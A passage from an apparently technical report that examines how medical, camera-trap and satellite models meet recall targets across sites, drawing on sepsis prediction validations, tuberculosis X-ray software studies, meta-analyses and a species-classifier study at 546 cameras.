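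Epic released a second version in 2022, and by August 2025 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 visits at four health systems: the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory Healthcare and MetroHealth. For each system, the study found the threshold at which the model flagged 60% of patients with sepsis before onset. The AUROC in the table, also called the C statistic, measures how well the scores separate patients with sepsis from the rest.

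| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% recall (scores run from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Patients with sepsis left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Recall if those patients count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

All four sites meet a 60% recall target because Wong and colleagues chose each site's threshold to reach it. These thresholds also show how many sites would meet the target with a shared threshold, since a site reaches 60% only if the shared threshold is no higher than its own. By this calculation, which is not in the paper, all four sites meet the target at a threshold of 14, three at 20, two at 33 and none at 40. The comparison is approximate because each site had fine-tuned the model on its own past patients, so the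 same score does not mean quite the same thing at every site.

A shared threshold of 14 would meet the target at every site but cause many needless alerts at Emory and MetroHealth. If the target also requires a precision of at least 20% in addition to 60% recall, three of the four sites meet it.

The last row of the table, also calculated here, covers patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival, before standard blood count results were available. Epic advises against using the model's scores for these patients, and Wong and colleagues excluded them. The model still gave hospitals no usable warning for them, and if they are counted as missed, no site reaches 60%.

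Recall also depends on whether patients or individual scores are counted. The model updates its score every 15 minutes, and the 60% figure counts a patient as found if any score before the onset of sepsis passes the threshold. Wong and colleagues also counted each score from the four hours before onset separately. Of these scores, 25% passed the threshold at Michigan, 42% at OHSU, 44% at Emory and 37% at MetroHealth. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found that the same model's AUROC also changed, from 0.86 when they counted patients to 0.62 when they counted scores.

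The definition of sepsis may make the model look better than it is. Wong and colleagues counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered both antibiotics and a culture of blood or another body fluid. The calculation therefore leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody treated. An alert may also prompt the orders that make a patient count as a case, but this effect was probably small, because the rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the new version was installed.

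### Sepsis Watch at four emergency departments

Duke University developed another model, Sepsis Watch, on its own patients in North Carolina. In *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues applied it without local fine-tuning to 205,005 visits at four emergency departments of Summa Health in Ohio. They set each department's threshold in two ways, first for 20% precision and then for 60% recall.

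| Emergency department | Visits | AUROC | Recall at 20% precision | Precision at 60% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akron City | 121,131 | 0.919 | 76.2% | 23.9% |
| Barberton | 48,244 | 0.906 | 70.9% | 23.1% |
| Green | 22,893 | 0.960 | 27.0% | 16.3% |
| Wadsworth | 12,737 | 0.928 | 61.2% | 20.1% |

At 20% precision, three of the four departments meet a recall target of 60%, and two meet a target of 70%. Averaging the recalls in proportion to visits gives 69%, which conceals the failure at Green. (The paper gives neither the shares nor this average.)

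Green has the lowest recall but the highest AUROC. AUROC does not depend on how common sepsis is, but precision does, and sepsis was probably rarer at Green. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, concludes that performance was strong "with little variation" between sites. That description fits the AUROCs but not the recalls.

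The failure at Green is also less severe than it looks from the recall of 27%. If the required precision were lowered from 20% to 16.3%, recall there would rise to 60%, and staff would check about six alerts for each true case instead of five. A small increase in the permitted number of false alarms can therefore move a site from far below a recall target to exactly on it.

These recalls come from the preprint, but its discussion contains a conflicting figure for Akron City, a recall of 84% at the same precision of 20%. Either figure would put the department above both targets.

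The two sepsis studies can't be combined into one share of eight sites, because Sepsis Watch used a different definition of sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a single model against three common definitions in 198,494 patient visits and found that its performance varied substantially. Two hospitals with the same patients and the same model could therefore report different recalls if they defined sepsis differently.

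### Chest X-rays and an official target

For most medical models, researchers choose the recall target themselves. For tuberculosis, however, the World Health Organization (WHO) has set minimum targets of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity for a triage test, which is used to decide who should get a more expensive laboratory test. Specificity is the recall for the label "no tuberculosis", so the WHO target works like a min-recall target with a separate level for each label. WHO (2025) has since updated its 2014 targets for tests used in tuberculosis screening.

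Several companies sell software that scores chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. Worodria, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison*, found that several of these programs met the minimum triage target in people with a cough. Results differed by country and type of patient. Setting thresholds for each population improved the results, except in people with HIV, people aged 50 or over, and people who had had tuberculosis before.

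*Implementation of Digital Chest X-Ray with Computer-Aided Detection for Tuberculosis Screening* covers 238 patients with advanced HIV at a clinic in Maputo, Mozambique, whose X-rays the software scored using the national threshold. The software flagged 58 of the 116 patients with tuberculosis, a sensitivity of 50% (95% confidence interval 41% to 59%), and its specificity was 92%. The sensitivity is well below the 90% target, even allowing for the small number of patients.

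Based on the published counts, lowering the threshold to flag every X-ray that the software rated as abnormal in any way would have raised sensitivity to 63% and lowered specificity to 82%. The software rated the X-rays of the other 43 patients with tuberculosis as normal. Reaching 90% sensitivity would have meant flagging most of those as well.

In Lusaka, Zambia, by contrast, Somwe, Maimbolwa and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,890 X-rays and then picked a threshold at which sensitivity matched the WHO target (*Evaluating InferVision's Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) algorithm for Tuberculosis (TB) screening*). Counting Lusaka as a success and Maputo as a failure would mostly reflect this difference in method. The studies also used different reference standards. In Lusaka, a laboratory test had to confirm tuberculosis, while the Maputo figures include patients whom doctors diagnosed without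 laboratory confirmation.

### What a pooled sensitivity of 90% can hide

Most medical models have published results from only one or two places, so reviewers often combine studies of different models for the same disease. The pooled average can be a poor guide to performance at a new site. In *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus*, nine studies that tested models on independent patients had a pooled sensitivity of 90%, only two points below the studies that used internal data alone, but the 95% prediction interval for a new study ran from 32% to 99%.

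In the random-effects models described earlier, the pooled sensitivity is the middle of the distribution across studies on the log-odds scale. The pooled sensitivity here is exactly 90%, so about half of new studies would fall below a 90% target. Some of the spread between studies comes from differences between the models they tested, so it overstates how much a single model would vary between hospitals.

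Chance and differing thresholds can also make results look more varied than they are. *Deep learning models for pancreatic cancer detection on CT* reports an $I^2$ of 87.4% for sensitivity, meaning that an estimated 87.4% of the variation between studies is due to real differences instead of chance. The estimate fell to 37.1% with a method that considers sensitivity and specificity together, and to below 3% with one that adjusts for sample size. A wide range of published recalls is therefore not enough to conclude that a model fails at some hospitals.

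### A species classifier at 546 camera traps

Camera traps provide many more sites. Ecologists have known for years that a classifier trained on images from some cameras can fail on images from others. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), by Beery, Van Horn and Perona, made the problem widely known in computer vision, and the WILDS camera-trap dataset tests for the same weakness. Newer classifiers learn from far more images and can identify species worldwide.

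In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested one of these, BioCLIP 2, which covers more than 800,000 species, at 546 cameras from 17 datasets without any local training. For each camera, they divided the photos into periods of about a month, averaged the recalls of the species seen in each period, and then averaged over periods.

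The mean over all cameras was 84.3%. The classifier scored above 90% at 161 cameras and between 50% and 80% at another 162. Jeon and colleagues give only the counts, but 161 cameras is 29% of the total. Min-recall calculated over the same periods can't be higher than average recall, so at most 29% of cameras would exceed a 90% min-recall target.

Even this figure was obtained under favourable conditions. Jeon and colleagues told the classifier which species to expect at each camera, kept only photos in which a detection program had detected an animal with high confidence, and left out species with fewer than ten photos in a period. At ten randomly chosen cameras, including the rare species lowered average recall from 82.5% to 73.1%, and letting the classifier choose among all 1,096 classes in the collection lowered it to 37.8%.

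Local training did not reliably solve the problem. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier on past photos from each of 20 cameras, chosen to cover the full range from good to poor results, and tested it on the same camera's next period. Their recommended method adjusts only a small set of added weights and corrects for the much larger number of photos of common species. The last two columns are counts from their results for each camera.

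| Model | Average | Worst camera | Cameras at 80% or more | Cameras at 90% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No local training | 75.8% | 55.8% | 8 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on past photos | 53.2% | 11.4% | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Recommended method on past photos | 82.2% | 70.1% | 10 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Recommended method on photos from all periods | 90.4% | 82.0% | 20 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

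Ordinary fine-tuning made the classifier much worse. At a typical camera, two species account for about 71% of the photos, and a model trained on these photos performs poorly on the rest. The recommended method raised average recall by more than six points and greatly improved the worst camera, but the number of cameras reaching the 90% target fell by one, because two slipped from just above it to 89.9% and only one rose above it. An ecologist who needs 80% recall would prefer the model trained with the recommended method, and so would almost anyone who looked at the size of these changes instead of the count at 90%.

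Results for regional classifiers are more uniform, but each result covers a larger area. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) describes DeepFaune-SSA, a classifier for African wildlife. It named the species correctly in 90.1% of 27,678 images from datasets not used in training, with accuracies between 89.4% and 91.3% in desert, savanna and woodland. Each habitat combines many cameras, so accuracy could still vary widely between individual cameras. The confidence interval for the overall accuracy, 89.4% to 90.8%, accounts for differences between cameras, but it describes the average rather than the range across cameras.

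### Satellite images by region

Evaluations of satellite models can show where a model is weaker, but they seldom report recall by region, which is needed to calculate the share of regions that meet a recall target.

*Scalable Geospatial Data Generation Using AlphaEarth Foundations Model* (2025) tests models that map vegetation from AlphaEarth, which summarizes satellite data for each patch of land as a list of numbers. The test areas were a strip of southern Canada, a strip of western Canada and the part of the contiguous United States south of 41.6 degrees latitude, which the training data did not include. For broad vegetation types, accuracy averaged 14 percentage points lower in southern Canada than in western Canada. All four models had similar scores within each Canadian area, so switching between them would not have closed the gap. The choice of model mattered more in the southern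 United States, where the best two reached an accuracy of 68%.

The ranking of satellite models can also depend on whether researchers compare average performance or its variation between places. *GeoBS* (2025) introduces scores for how unevenly a model's performance is spread over the map. CROMA, a model pretrained on large amounts of satellite data, was more accurate than a similar model called SatMAE in almost every comparison, but its performance was also much more uneven. These results do not show which model would meet a target in more regions, because a model can be uneven by doing very well in some places without doing worse than its competitor anywhere.

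A low score in one region may mean that the model transfers badly or that the region is hard to map for any model. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Temporal Geospatial Foundation Models Improve Global Above-Ground Biomass Estimation* (2026) makes a comparison that can separate the two. For each of Africa, South Asia and South America, it compares a model trained only on that region, one trained everywhere else and one trained on all regions. If the first does well and the second badly, the problem is the shift between regions. If all three do badly, data from the region would not be enough to fix the problem. These models estimate the amount of plant material above ground, a continuous quantity, so a target for them would have to limit the error instead of setting a minimum recall.

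### Which sites have published results

The four health systems in the 2026 sepsis study include nine hospitals, about 1% of the 731 that use the model. They were not a random sample, since most belong to universities and all have staff who can carry out a validation study. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install such models without testing them on their own patients. A small hospital without data specialists is therefore less likely to discover that the model's recall is low, and a hospital that does discover this may switch the model off without publishing anything.

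Even a random sample of four sites would give only a rough estimate of the share of all sites that meet the recall target. If three of the four meet it, the 95% interval for the true share runs from 19% to 99%. If all four do, the true share could still be as low as 47%. These studies are much better evidence that serious failures can happen than of how often they happen.

With 546 cameras, the interval around the 29% share is narrow, roughly 26% to 33%, if the cameras are treated as independent. But Jeon and colleagues kept only cameras with more than 1,000 usable images over at least six months. This excludes cameras that broke down early or rarely photographed an animal, for which the share may be different.

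### Agreement and disagreement with the benchmarks

The results from real use support the main finding of the benchmark experiments, that a model can have a good average and still fail at many sites, but the failures are distributed differently. In the experiments by Tsibulsky and colleagues, ordinary training met a 90% min-recall target at 71% of iWildCam cameras, and almost no camera fell between 80% and 95%. BioCLIP 2 exceeded 90% average recall at only 29% of cameras, but the published counts and mean imply that at least 145 of the 546, more than a quarter, scored between 80% and 90%. Many more cameras were therefore close to the target than in the benchmark experiments.

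The benchmark probably had the easier task, since it tested at most three common labels at each camera. The measures also differ. A single unrecognizable species can reduce min-recall to zero but lowers an average over ten species by only ten points, so averaging would leave more cameras just below the target.

In Camelyon17, training on a single slide from the test hospital raised accuracy on that hospital's other slides by about 12 points. But at the camera traps, ordinary fine-tuning on local photos lowered average recall by more than 22 points. The tumour images were balanced between the two labels and mixed with data from other hospitals, while the classifier at each camera trained on a few months of photos dominated by one or two species.

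Vegetation, light and the mix of animals change over time, even at a fixed camera. With the recommended method, the classifier averaged 90.4% across the 20 cameras when trained on photos from every period, but 82.2% when trained only on past photos, partly because it had less data and partly because the next period looked different. A classifier that meets a recall target at a camera in one season may therefore miss it in the next, which a single test can't show.
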